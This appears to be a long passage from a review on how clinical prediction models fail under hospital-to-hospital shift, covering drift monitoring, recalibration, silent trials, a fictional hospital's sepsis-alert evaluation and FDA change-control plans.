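The pathology results mainly measure how well a model can recognise which hospital a slide came from, so their seemingly larger improvements are not directly comparable with the earlier results. Zhang (2025), in *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models*, added a small adversarial layer to existing foundation models, using 80 breast cancer slides from four hospitals. With a model called UNI, the AUROC for recognising the hospital fell from 0.95 to 0.58, while that for distinguishing two types of breast cancer fell only from 0.98 to 0.96. Across all 11 networks, the hospital AUROC ended between 0.49 and 0.76.

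All the slides came from one public collection, and the same four hospitals supplied the training and test slides. The study therefore shows that the layer can hide which hospital a slide came from, but not that it improves diagnosis at hospitals outside those four. The disease task was also unusually easy. Zhang kept only patches that another network, CONCH, had already classified correctly with high confidence, so the results would not have shown a loss of accuracy on difficult tissue.

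Other pathology studies suggest that results depend on the method and the task. *Discrepancy Minimization Improves Cross-Hospital Robustness in Digital Pathology* (2026) found that fine-tuning the foundation model worked better than training an extra layer on its fixed embeddings. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), all seven networks scored slightly higher on PCam, a standard test, after contrastive fine-tuning, but slightly lower on a set of breast slides. Most changes were around one percentage point, and a hospital would have to check the effect on its own task.

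In *Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift*, Zhang and Li (2026) trained models on health records from three hospital systems to predict death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and sudden deterioration, then tested them on a fourth system. Their method combined adversarial training with a penalty that favours embeddings that let the same prediction rule work at every hospital.

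| | Ordinary training | Practice-invariant training |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, training hospitals | 0.865 | 0.867 |
| AUROC, unseen hospital | 0.819 | 0.842 |
| Calibration error, unseen hospital | 0.055 | 0.039 |
| Accuracy in recognising the hospital | 72.1% | 39.7% |

This recovers about half of the AUROC that ordinary training lost at the new hospital. But the paper gives no confidence intervals, does not name the hospitals and reports one set of figures for three quite different outcomes. Results from a single unseen hospital also cannot show how much the gain would vary between hospitals.

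### When the hospital says something about risk

The strongest objection to removing site information is that hospitals can differ in ways that matter to patients. Suppose two hospitals supply equal numbers of patients, and a disease affects 10% of patients at the first and 2% at the second. If the embedding contains no information about the hospital, the average predicted risk has to be the same at both. An average of 6%, the prevalence across both hospitals, would be too low for the first and three times the true rate at the second.

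Removing information about the hospital can also make the diagnosis less accurate. Five out of six patients with the disease come from the first hospital, so even a perfect diagnosis gives a clue to which hospital a patient came from. A method that tries to remove every such clue will also remove some information about the disease. A more sensible aim is an embedding that doesn't reveal the hospital among patients with the same diagnosis. Zhang and Li state this aim, but their adversarial penalty doesn't compare patients with the same diagnosis.

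*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) tried to erase information about chest tubes from the embeddings of X-rays used to detect pneumothorax. One method, LEACE, removed the tube information that a linear classifier could use, while a modified version kept whatever the diagnosis implies about the tube. A test that ignored the diagnosis would have rated the modified version as retaining more tube information, but among patients with the same diagnosis the two were nearly equal. LEACE also hid the link between tube and diagnosis from linear classifiers without removing it.

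Comparing patients with the same outcome doesn't help if a hospital's practice changes the outcome. Zhang and Li assume that practice has no such effect, which is hard to accept for readmission within 30 days. A hospital that sends patients home early may well readmit more of them, and a model that can't account for this will underestimate their risk.

### Choosing predictors that stay stable

To decide which differences a model should ignore, developers need some idea of what causes them. Butler and colleagues recommend drawing a graph of the variables, with arrows from causes to effects, and marking the variables that a change of hospital or policy directly affects. A predictor is stable if the change does not alter its relationship with the outcome.

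In their lung cancer example, smoking raises the risk of cancer, and cancer causes weight loss. If a health service starts screening more people, it will find cancers earlier, before patients have lost much weight. The extra screening changes the link between cancer and weight loss, so a model that relies on weight loss will start to miss cases.

A second example is a model that predicts severe dementia within two years from a blood marker and from whether the patient takes donepezil, a drug for the symptoms of Alzheimer's disease. Some clinics prescribe the drug only when symptoms are advanced, so a prescription there suggests that severe dementia is close. A model trained at those clinics would overestimate the risk for patients with mild symptoms at a clinic that prescribes the drug early. Developers who know that prescribing habits differ can leave the drug out of the model before any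 patient gets a wrong prediction. Methods that learn from observed differences between hospitals can't learn to ignore the drug unless the training data include both kinds of clinic.

The argument depends on the graph being accurate, and Butler and colleagues warn that graphs of real systems are often wrong or incomplete. An unstable predictor may also be worth keeping. If prescribing habits differ only slightly, dropping the drug could reduce accuracy more than the shift would. Developers can't know this in advance, so Butler and colleagues suggest using a model with only stable predictors as a baseline for how well a model should do after a shift. Developers could then keep the unstable predictors only at hospitals where a local test shows that they help.

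### Recalibration and fine-tuning

A hospital that has recorded outcomes for its own patients can correct a model's predicted risks directly. The usual method, logistic recalibration, works on the logarithm of the odds:

new log-odds = *a* + *b* × (old log-odds)

The hospital estimates *a* and *b* from its own data. Changing *a* raises or lowers every predicted risk, which can restore a difference in average risk that removing site information eliminated. A value of *b* below 1 makes extreme predictions more moderate. For example, if *a* is 0 and *b* is 0.5, a predicted risk of 90% becomes 75% and one of 10% becomes 25%.

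Recalibration estimates only two numbers, so it needs far fewer patients than retraining. But like the odds correction, it leaves patients in the same order (as long as *b* is positive), so it can't repair a poor ranking. It can also hide errors within groups. If a model overestimates risk in younger patients and underestimates it in older ones, the average may already be right, and a single correction for the whole hospital will leave both errors in place.

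Some adjustments don't need local outcomes. *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination* (2026) tested stomach slide classifiers on each of five hospitals after training on the others. Mean-centring, which subtracts each hospital's average embedding so that differences in staining or scanning partly cancel out, raised the AUROC at four hospitals and lowered it at the fifth, from 0.860 to 0.850. The largest gain, from 0.784 to 0.806, could be due to chance. Like other ways of removing site information, mean-centring also removes part of the signal if a hospital's average differs because it has more cancer patients.

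Fine-tuning continues training on local data and changes some or all of the network's weights. Unlike recalibration, it can teach a model how disease looks on a new scanner. It can also teach the model local shortcuts and labelling errors. Even with local training, hospitals using Epic's sepsis model still had to choose their own thresholds. Butler and colleagues add that privacy law can restrict retraining on patients' records, partly because a model may memorise personal information.

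*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 705 studies and found that no single approach was consistently best, whether the network was left fixed, partly updated or fully updated. Only 173 of the studies (24.5%) tested the adapted model on independent external data. Ten (1.4%) reported on calibration or uncertainty, so there is very little evidence on whether fine-tuned imaging models give risk estimates that a hospital could safely use to set an alert.

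## Detecting failure after deployment

A hospital can recalibrate or retrain a model only after noticing that something is wrong. The best evidence comes from comparing predictions with confirmed diagnoses, which can take months to collect. Faster signals can give false alarms or miss real failures.

### What a hospital can monitor and how soon

| What to monitor | When it gives a result | Example of a problem | Main weakness |
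|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or malformed inputs | At once, for each patient | Glucose results arrive in the wrong unit | Wrong but plausible values get through |
| Distribution of inputs | Days to weeks | A new scanner produces darker images | Many changes are harmless |
| Distribution of scores | Days to weeks | The number of alerts doubles in a month | Scores can stay the same while risks change |
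| Clinicians' overrides | The same day | Radiologists start rejecting results for films from one machine | Clinicians also override correct advice |
| Accuracy | Weeks to years | Sensitivity has fallen | Slow, and treatment can change the outcome |

Guan and colleagues distinguish gradual drift from sudden failures, in which a single unreadable image or extreme laboratory value leads to a confident wrong prediction. Software can catch many sudden failures by checking that each input is present, in the right unit and within a plausible range, and withholding the prediction if it isn't. This check takes the least effort, and it can protect the patient whose data are wrong. The software should also count how often it fills in missing values, because many programs substitute a typical value, and if a laboratory feed fails, the model may keep producing normal-looking scores for everyone.

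Overrides are harder to interpret. In the Imperial College experiment, physicians stopped 29% of safe recommendations, so the number of overrides is a poor measure of the model's errors. A change in the override rate is more useful, especially if it affects only one ward or machine. Even then, a fall could mean that the model has improved or that staff have stopped checking it.

### Testing whether the inputs have changed

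A two-sample test measures whether two groups of patients differ by more than chance would explain. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for one input at a time. Let F₀(x) be the share of reference patients whose value is x or lower, and F₁(x) the same share among recent patients. The test uses the largest gap between them:

D = maximum over x of |F₀(x) − F₁(x)|

Suppose 60% of reference patients have a lactate of 2 or lower, compared with 45% of recent ones. D is then at least 0.15. If the reference group is much larger than the recent group of *n* patients, D exceeds about 1.36/√*n* by chance in 5% of tests. For 100 recent patients the limit is about 0.14, so a gap of 0.15 is significant at the 5% level.

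A model with many inputs needs a stricter limit, because some inputs will differ by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With 34 inputs, the limit rises to about 1.90/√*n*, which is 0.19 for 100 patients and 0.085 for 500. The same lactate gap would therefore go undetected with only 100 patients.

The test assumes that the measurements in each group are independent, which is false if several come from the same patient. To be useful for monitoring, it also needs a reference period in which the model worked well and the mix of patients was typical. If January is compared with July, for example, any difference may be due only to flu season. Because the test examines each input separately, it can miss a change in how inputs combine, such as fever no longer accompanying a fast heart rate.

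Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), a team led from the Karolinska Institutet in Sweden, measured how many patients such a test needs in *AEGIS*. They compared intensive care patients from two hospitals on 34 inputs. Their drift score is the share of inputs that differ significantly, and a score of 0.30 triggers the first warning. For each batch size, they drew 100 batches from the reference hospital and 100 from the other.

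| Patients per batch | AUROC for telling the hospitals apart | Average drift score, other hospital | Batches from other hospital that triggered a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 0% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0% |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 11% |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 100% |

The difference between the hospitals was the same in every row. The score rose because larger batches make smaller differences significant. It therefore doesn't measure the size of a shift, and a hospital that changes its batch size has to reset the threshold. With batches of 100 patients, a lower threshold would have separated the two hospitals perfectly. None of the reference hospital's batches triggered a false warning, but with 100 batches the true rate could still be about 3%, or one or two false warnings a year from weekly tests.

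A classifier two-sample test can detect changes in combinations of inputs. Developers train a classifier to tell recent patients from reference patients, and if it does better than chance on held-out patients, the groups differ. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* tested such methods on 186,266 retinal photographs. It recommends testing them next on shifts that a deployed product has encountered.

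In Toronto, Subasri and colleagues applied a two-sample test to their model's outputs instead of its inputs. This ignores changes in inputs that the model barely uses, perhaps including the troponin upgrade. They used a rolling 14-day window, roughly the average hospital stay, and got the best results by testing 1,000 hospital stays at a time. They chose the test for its performance on artificial changes, such as random noise added to the records, so it may not be the best one for real shifts.

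Tests on a model's scores cannot detect a pure relation shift, in which the risk for patients with the same inputs changes but the mix of inputs does not. A fixed model's scores depend only on its inputs, so detecting this shift requires data on patients' outcomes.

### Estimating accuracy without diagnoses

A calibrated model's scores can be used to estimate its accuracy before anyone confirms a diagnosis. Suppose a classifier labels a patient as sick when the predicted risk *p* is above 50%. If the model is calibrated, that label is right with probability *p*, and a "healthy" label is right with probability 1 − *p*. Therefore

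expected accuracy = average of max(*p*, 1 − *p*) = 0.5 + average of |*p* − 0.5|

For five patients with predicted risks of 95%, 80%, 60%, 30% and 10%, the probabilities of a correct label are 95%, 80%, 60%, 70% and 90%, so the expected accuracy is their average, 79%.

The method assumes that the model is still calibrated for the new patients, but a shift can easily break that calibration. If a new scanner makes tumours look like healthy tissue, the model may misclassify them with high confidence, which will raise the estimated accuracy.

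In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, Guan and Zhou (2026) tested a confidence index equal to twice the average of |*p* − 0.5|. They applied PathGen-CLIP, a model that matches tissue images with written descriptions, to small images from five hospitals. Half of the images showed a tumour. Three hospitals that used the same scanner served as the reference. The other two each used a different scanner, and they drew 20 batches of 5,000 images from each of these two hospitals.

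| | Hospital 4 | Hospital 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Input shift, two general measures | About 25 times normal variation | About 25 times normal variation |
| Input shift, Mahalanobis distance | About 130 times | About 270 times |
| Change in AUROC | −0.23 to −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.06 |
| Change in confidence index | −0.05 to −0.06 | +0.09 to +0.12 |

Every measure of input shift would have raised an alarm at both hospital 4 and hospital 5, but the model got worse only at hospital 4. Hospital 5's images had shifted about twice as much as hospital 4's by the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the new images lie from the centre of the reference images.

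The two kinds of alarm differ because an input test reacts to any change in the images, whereas performance falls only if the change brings the scores of sick and healthy patients closer together. At hospital 4, the scores for tumour and normal tissue overlapped heavily around 50%, but at hospital 5 they stayed well apart even though the images looked different. A shift alarm is therefore a good reason to collect diagnoses quickly, but not to switch off a model.

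The confidence index moved in the right direction at both hospitals. However, if the scores had been calibrated throughout, its fall at hospital 4 would imply that accuracy dropped by only about 3 percentage points. That is hard to reconcile with such a large fall in AUROC, so the index seems to have badly understated the decline in performance. The two hospitals also provide only two independent tests of the method, because repeated batches from one hospital are not independent. An index that went up or down at random would get both directions right a quarter of the time.

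### Why accuracy takes months to measure

Suppose a model's sensitivity is 80%. After 100 confirmed cases, the standard error of the estimate is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 100) = 0.04

or 4 percentage points. A fall to 70% is then 2.5 standard errors, large enough to see fairly clearly. At five cases a week, collecting 100 takes about 20 weeks. Even then, if the hospital acts only on a statistically significant fall, it has roughly a 30% chance of missing this one. A five-point fall would need about four times as many cases, or a year and a half.

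During those 20 weeks, the model misses about ten more patients than it would have at its old sensitivity. Detection takes longer if diagnoses take time to confirm. It also takes far longer for the small patient groups that *TRIAGE*, a 2026 review, recommends monitoring as well. A group with a tenth of the cases would need nearly four years to reach 100.

Hospitals can instead keep a running total on a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* cites earlier work that used these charts to track the performance of medical AI. To detect a fall from 80% to 70% in the share of cases the model finds, a hospital could add 3 points for each case it misses and subtract 1 for each case it finds, never letting the total drop below zero. If the alarm sounds at 20 points, the average times until an alarm are as follows.

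| True sensitivity | Cases until the alarm | Weeks at five cases a week |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (false alarm) | About 555 | 111 |
| 70% | About 70 | 14 |
| 40% | About 15 | 3 |

The chart detects a severe failure within weeks, but it speeds up detection of a moderate one much less because each case provides little information.

All these calculations assume that the hospital finds out about the cases the model missed. If doctors order confirming tests mainly for flagged patients, many missed cases are never counted and the measured sensitivity is too high. The hospital can correct for this by also checking a random sample of unflagged patients. This takes a lot of work, because in the earlier pneumothorax example, a review of 100 unflagged films would find only two or three missed cases.

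### When treatment changes the outcome

Even a complete set of outcomes can give a misleading picture of a model's accuracy if staff have acted on its predictions, because successful treatment makes correct warnings look like false alarms. The problem is smaller for models that detect something already present. Treating a collapsed lung doesn't change what the earlier X-ray showed, so an expert can still check the model's answer against the film. The expert should not see the model's output, because it could influence their judgment.

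Models that predict a future event need a different design. A silent trial measures how well the model predicts before anyone responds to it, but the results become outdated as patients and treatments change. Once the model is live, a hospital can hide its alerts for a small, randomly chosen group of patients, who still get usual care. Outcomes in that group show what happens without the alerts, and comparing them with everyone else's outcomes shows whether the alerts help.

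Hiding useful alerts can harm patients. In the earlier example, half of flagged patients deteriorated without extra treatment and a fifth did with it. Hiding the alerts for 100 flagged patients would let the hospital estimate the untreated risk with a standard error of 5 percentage points, but about 30 more patients would deteriorate. Such a trial is easiest to justify when a model is new and nobody knows whether its alerts help. If good evidence already shows that they do, the hospital could randomize only patients just below and just above the alert threshold, where the benefit of treatment is least certain. The result would then apply only to those patients.

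Hospitals can record the model's output, which version produced it, and what staff did next. Analysts can then compare patients who received similar treatment. This costs less than a randomised comparison but gives weaker evidence, because doctors don't choose whom to treat at random.

### Deciding whether to release an updated model

Updating a model creates a new risk, because the replacement may be worse. AEGIS is a set of rules for deciding whether to replace a model. It assesses the safety of the new model and the one already in use separately. The table gives the main rules from its sepsis demonstration. The software checks them in order until one applies, and the alarm runs separately.

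| Output | Main rule |
|---|---|
| Reject | The new model's sensitivity is below 65% on a fixed set of test patients |
| Clinical review | Its sensitivity is below 66%, or more than 1.5 points below that of the first approved model |
| Conditional approval | Between 30% and 70% of inputs have shifted |
| Approve | None of the above |
| Alarm about the model in use | It performs poorly on recent patients, or more than 90% of inputs have shifted |

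Afdideh and colleagues updated a sepsis model ten times. They designed the last five updates to test the system's rules for rejecting a model or raising an alarm, so correct outputs in those updates show that the software follows its rules, but not that it would catch an unplanned failure. In the final update, they added 25,000 corrupted records to the training data. Sensitivity fell to 43%, and the system rejected the new model and raised an alarm about the old one. The AUROC was still 0.91, so a hospital that monitored only the AUROC would have seen little sign of a problem.

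Two details of the demonstration would need changing before a hospital used it. The system sent one update with a sensitivity of 70.2% to clinical review but approved the next, with 69.7%, because a severe input shift had triggered the alarm and suspended the comparison with the first approved model. The comparison is suspended because a hospital needs a replacement sooner if its current model is at risk. But the new model had passed only on the old test patients, which is weak evidence that it would work on the changed data. The demonstration also added every batch to the training data, even when the system rejected the resulting model. A hospital should isolate corrupted records so that the next model doesn't learn from them too.

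A second demonstration used real differences between groups of brain tumour patients. The score measured the overlap between the model's outline of the tumour and the reference outline, where 1 is perfect. The seventh update scored 0.742 on the fixed test set. The system rejected the next five, which scored between 0.698 and 0.723, because it allowed no drop in score from the last approved model. If it had allowed a drop of just over 0.019, it would have approved all five.

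Meanwhile, the overlap on incoming patients rose from 0.89 at the seventh update to 0.93 at the eleventh. Each batch was different, so the later patients may have been easier, or the fixed test set may no longer have represented the patients arriving. A hospital can check by running the old and new models on the same recent patients as well as on the fixed set.

AEGIS is a proof of concept with illustrative thresholds. Its sepsis model used measurements from the whole intensive care stay, including how long it lasted, so it couldn't have predicted sepsis in time. The drift score measures only shifts in the inputs. The researchers recommend confidence intervals instead of simple cut-offs when there are fewer than about 500 recent patients, which will often be the case in a single hospital.

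In the United States, a manufacturer can agree with the FDA in advance on which changes it may make without a new application. Afdideh and colleagues built AEGIS to support these agreements, because the official guidance doesn't specify which measurements or thresholds should trigger an update. They note that the European Union has no equivalent procedure.

### When to retrain, restrict or withdraw a model

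A hospital should diagnose the problem before retraining the model. If a laboratory feed has broken, the hospital should repair it, because a model retrained on the faulty data may fail once the feed works again. If the predicted risks are wrong but the model still ranks patients well by risk, recalibration is usually enough.

Subasri and colleagues found that updating their model when the test detected a shift worked better than updating at fixed intervals. The best results came from updating every 120 days on the previous 60 days of data, which allowed for delays in recording outcomes. Training for longer made the model overfit and lose what it had learned earlier.

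One study reported that an updated model's AUROC was 0.44 higher than the unchanged model's during the pandemic. That figure is hard to believe because an AUROC can't exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have had to average 0.56 or less, close to chance, yet the study found no overall shift for the pandemic period. It's plausible that updating helped, but a hospital shouldn't expect a gain of that size. The updates were also simulated on past records, so no patient's treatment depended on them. It's reasonable to train a candidate model when a shift alarm goes off, but that model should pass a separate test before release.

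| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| An input is missing or impossible | Withhold the prediction for that patient and repair the source |
| Inputs have shifted, effect unknown | Have experts check a sample of recent cases |
| Predicted risks are wrong, ranking is intact | Recalibrate and review the alert threshold |
| Ranking is worse, cause is known and correct labels are available | Retrain, then compare the old and new models on recent patients |
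| The failure affects one scanner, ward or patient group | Stop using the model there and continue elsewhere |
| Sensitivity is below the agreed minimum, or serious errors have no known cause | Switch the model off |

The hospital should set a minimum acceptable sensitivity before the model goes live, when nobody has a reason to excuse a bad result. This minimum should depend on how well staff do without the model and how much harm a missed case causes. For a dangerous condition, a hospital can restrict the model on evidence too weak to prove that sensitivity has fallen, since waiting could harm more patients than a temporary restriction would. But switching off a model that still helps also harms patients, so a single missed case rarely justifies switching it off unless the error points to a fault that will affect others.

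Hospitals also need a plan for working without the model. *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (2021) recommends preparing to remove a system safely if it fails, harms patients or consistently underperforms. The same plan should apply if technical support ends, for example because the supplier goes out of business. If a sepsis alert is removed, staff might go back to a simple checklist, which they should practise using while the model is still running.

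## What to check before relying on a model

A hospital can find many of the faults described so far before a model affects any patient. The checks below are in rough order of effort, so a hospital can reject a weak model after reading a few documents instead of after months of testing. The example is a fictional hospital, Westfen, which has 9,000 adult ward stays a year. About 360 of those patients develop sepsis on the ward. A supplier offers Westfen a sepsis alert with an AUROC of 0.88, a sensitivity of 80% and a PPV of 30%.

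### What the developer should show

| Check | Evidence that would satisfy it | Result that should stop deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | A written statement of which patients the model is for, when it runs and what staff should do with the output | The hospital wants it for other patients or another decision |
| Label | A definition close to the patient's actual condition, and a sample of cases that clinicians have checked | The label is a bill, a cost or an order, and nobody has compared it with patients' health |
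| Timing of predictors | Results from scores produced before staff suspected the condition | Those results are close to chance |
| Sites | Separate results for each hospital, including one like the buyer's | Every test patient came from a hospital that supplied training data |
| Subgroups | Sensitivity and calibration for each group, with the number of cases | The model does much worse in a group the hospital often treats, and staff have no other safeguard |
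| Suspect cues | Results with the cue removed or swapped, or among patients alike in it | Performance collapses |
| Simple baseline | A comparison with an existing clinical score at the same number of alerts | The simple score does as well |

Westfen wants to warn ward nurses about sepsis before anyone has started to treat it. The supplier's documents describe the same use, and the model's sepsis label requires a suspected infection and new organ failure, not a billing code. But the AUROC of 0.88 includes scores from after doctors had begun to act. Westfen asks for results from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, and should judge the product by that AUROC, which is 0.79.

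Even without scores from after treatment, the data can still reflect a doctor's suspicion. Finlayson and colleagues cite a study in which, for most laboratory tests, the time of the order mattered more to a predictive model than the result. Westfen's supplier therefore compares patients whose nurses measured vital signs equally often. The AUROC among these patients is 0.76, so the model isn't simply detecting which patients already worry the nurses. For a skin classifier, the equivalent test is the ink experiment described earlier, in which specificity differed by up to 40% depending on the marker.

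The supplier tested the model at five teaching hospitals, where 8% of patients developed sepsis, and advertises a positive predictive value (PPV) of 30%. With a sensitivity of 80%, that PPV implies a specificity of about 84%. At Westfen, only 4% of patients develop sepsis, so the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of 17%.

Results are similar for men and women and across age groups, but the supplier left out patients having chemotherapy, so it has no evidence that the alert works for them. It also hasn't compared the alert with a simple clinical score. Neither gap rules the product out, but Westfen will have to make the comparison itself.

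### Judging the supplier's published study

TRIPOD+AI is a 27-item checklist for reporting how a prediction model was developed or tested. Authors should report where the patients came from, how they defined the outcome and predictors, how they dealt with missing data, and how the model performed, including any differences between groups. Wong and colleagues followed the checklist when they tested Epic's sepsis model in four health systems.

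PROBAST+AI helps readers of such a study judge how likely the results are to be biased and whether they apply to the readers' own patients. Its questions cover the participants and data, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. Westfen's reviewers would record the missing chemotherapy patients in this assessment.

DECIDE-AI covers small, early studies in which clinicians use a system on real patients. It asks researchers to describe who the users were, how they learned to use the system, how closely they followed its advice, what errors and harms occurred, and whether anyone changed the system during the study. Earlier accuracy studies rarely include this information.

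A study can follow the TRIPOD+AI reporting checklist completely and still describe a bad model, because the checklist covers what authors disclose and sets no minimum performance. A missing item is still informative. For example, if a paper omits when the model received each predictor, a buyer can't rule out label leakage.

### What the hospital should test itself

| Check | Evidence that would satisfy it | Result that should stop deployment |
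|---|---|---|
| Local validation | Sensitivity, PPV and calibration in the hospital's own recent patients, with confidence intervals | Sensitivity is below a minimum the hospital set beforehand |
| Threshold | A written decision by clinicians on how many false alarms they would accept for each true one | No threshold finds enough cases at that price |
| Alarms a day | A count for each ward and shift, including repeat alarms for the same patient | Staff on duty couldn't answer them all |
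| Silent trial | Live results close to those from past records | Live results are much worse, and nobody can explain and correct the cause |
| Named owner | One person with the time to watch the model and the authority to pause it | Nobody accepts the job |
| Off switch | A rehearsal in which staff turned the model off and worked without it | Only the supplier can turn it off |

Westfen runs the model on last year's records, which contain enough sepsis cases for a reasonably precise estimate. Westfen counts a case as found only if the alert came before sepsis began.

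| Alert setting | Patients flagged in a year | Flagged patients with sepsis | Sensitivity | PPV | Patients flagged a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's default | 1,800 | 216 | 60% | 12% | 4.9 |
| Middle | 1,080 | 180 | 50% | 17% | 3.0 |
| High | 540 | 126 | 35% | 23% | 1.5 |

At the default setting, sensitivity is 60% instead of the advertised 80%. A difference in prevalence alone would not have changed sensitivity, so something else differs too. Westfen's doctors order fewer blood tests than doctors at the teaching hospitals, so the model often runs without their results.

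The ward clinicians had agreed to accept an average of five false alarms for each true one. The default setting produces more than seven, and the middle setting exactly five. Westfen then sets its existing score, which adds up points for abnormal vital signs, to flag the same number of patients, 1,080. That score finds 144 cases (40%), compared with the model's 180. The model is better, but the existing score already provides much of the same benefit for free.

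One flagged patient can set off several alarms in a night, because a score that hovers around the threshold can cross it repeatedly. At the middle setting, Westfen counts 11 alarms a day from three patients. It decides to limit messages to one per patient every eight hours, after checking in the records that this wouldn't silence many timely warnings.

For a language model that reads outside documents, simulated attacks also belong at this stage.

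### The silent trial

Testing a model on past records can't show whether it will receive the right data at the right moment. *The silent trial* describes a model that used scans to predict which infants with a swollen kidney had an obstruction. Its AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.50 in a silent trial, in which nobody acted on its predictions. The team found that the patients' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had all changed. After they corrected for these changes, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two independent sets of silent-trial data.

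*Surfacing best practices for AI software development and integration in healthcare*, a 2023 editorial that introduces a collection of reports from hospital teams, describes an emerging consensus that silent trials should come before clinical use. There is much less agreement on how to run one. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, cites a survey by Tikhomirov and colleagues, who found that researchers used the term inconsistently and that no formal guidance existed. A supplier's "silent trial" may therefore have been two weeks of checking that the software runs, so a hospital should ask how many cases the trial included and what result would have counted as failure.

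Westfen decides in advance that it will stop if staff would have to see more than ten flagged patients for each early warning. An early warning is an alert that arrives before anyone has ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test. Westfen then runs the model for three months without showing staff its alerts.

| | All wards | Medical wards | Surgical wards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 90 | 60 | 30 |
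| Patients flagged | 270 | 150 | 120 |
| Early warnings | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Patients flagged per early warning | 13.5 | 8.3 | 60 |

Across all wards, the model flags 36 of the 90 sepsis patients before onset, a sensitivity of 40% instead of the expected 50%. Chance could explain the gap, but the team also finds a cause. The old records date each blood result from when the nurse took the sample, but the live system receives the result about an hour later. The test on past records therefore gave the model results before they would have been available. Retraining can't remove this delay, so 40% is the more realistic figure.

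By its own rule, Westfen can't use the alert throughout the hospital. The surgical wards are the main problem, perhaps because patients often have a fever and a fast heart rate after an operation. The alert did better on the medical wards, so using it only there seems sensible. But Westfen chose those wards after seeing the results, so part of the difference may be luck. It therefore repeats the silent trial there for another three months. The model flags 155 patients and gives 16 early warnings, or one for every 9.7 patients flagged. The alert passes, but by a smaller margin than the first trial suggested.

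### Westfen's decision

With only 16 early warnings to go on, the true number of flagged patients per early warning could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 17. Westfen decides to run the alert on the medical wards for six months and then review the result, while keeping it off on the surgical wards. The alert goes to one rapid-response nurse, who can expect fewer than two flagged patients a day.

Nobody saw the warnings during the silent trial, so it couldn't show whether they help patients. Westfen switches the alert on in its four medical wards one at a time, in random order, to compare wards with and without it. This comparison is far too small to show a difference in deaths, but it can show whether patients get antibiotics sooner. If they don't, there is little reason to keep paying for the product.

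An intensive care consultant becomes the owner and gets half a day a week for the job. She receives the monitoring results and can pause the alert without asking a committee. Finlayson and colleagues recommend that hospitals also give frontline staff a way to report suspected shifts, because a nurse may notice a new blood-test routine long before it appears in a monthly report. They suggest that the IT department tell the people overseeing the model about every system change that could affect the model's inputs.

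During a rehearsal, the ward staff turn the alert off for a night and go back to the vital-signs score. They find that the screen goes blank but the nurse's pager keeps sounding, and that only the supplier's help desk, which closes at six, can stop it. Westfen delays the launch until the supplier has fixed the problem.

### What the clinician should check

| Check | What would satisfy it | When to set the output aside |
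|---|---|---|
| Does this patient resemble those tested? | The test results include patients of this kind | The developer excluded such patients |
| What can the model not see? | The facts that matter most are among its inputs | The decisive fact is missing, such as how the patient looks or a result from another hospital |
| What if the clinician disagrees? | A quick check settles it, such as repeating the vital signs or looking at the original film | No check is possible in time, so the clinician takes the safer course and asks a senior colleague |

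A clinician can't make these checks without information from the hospital. Westfen prints a card that lists the model's inputs, the groups missing from its tests and its results on the medical wards. The card also mentions that the alert misses more than half of sepsis cases.

Suppose a patient having chemotherapy is shivering and confused, but the model gives a low score. Chemotherapy can keep the white cell count down during an infection, and the model has no input for confusion. The nurse should disregard the score and call a doctor.

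A different patient sets off the alert, and the doctor thinks his fast heart rate is due to pain. She examines him, treats the pain and asks the nurse to repeat his observations in an hour. She records the disagreement by choosing a reason from a short list, so overruling the alert takes little effort.

Under Westfen's rule for the wards, staff can add an examination because of an alert but can never cancel one because of a low score. This limits the harm from missed cases, as long as low scores don't make staff less careful. The rule wouldn't suit a model meant to save work, such as one that lets radiologists skip films it classifies as normal. Before launching such a model, the hospital needs strong evidence about missed cases, because clinicians might never review them.

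### What regulatory approval covers

A hospital can't assume that a regulator has reviewed its model. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that US law excludes some software from the definition of a medical device, including certain tools that advise clinicians and let them independently review the basis for the advice. Most of the software the FDA has authorised came through a route that requires the product to be "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, a judgement that doesn't take the hospital's own patients into account.

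The FDA sets out its current position on planned changes in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), final guidance issued that August. To get the advance agreement described earlier, a manufacturer includes a plan in its original application that describes the changes, how the company will develop and test them, and their likely effects. The guidance is not binding, but the plans have had a legal basis since 2022. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* points out that a plan does not give blanket permission for a model to keep learning by itself, be put to new uses or be replaced without restriction.

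According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version of Fibresolve, a lung diagnosis system, had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original, on patients kept separate from the training data. The manufacturer also had to check that the new version was no worse in subgroups.

Few products have a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that researchers found one for 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. Among the devices with a plan for notifying users, 70% used changes to the labelling or instructions and 30% used direct correspondence. A hospital could therefore miss an update that changes how often the model raises an alarm. Westfen's contract requires the supplier to write to the owner before any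 update and to let the hospital test the new version on recent patients first.

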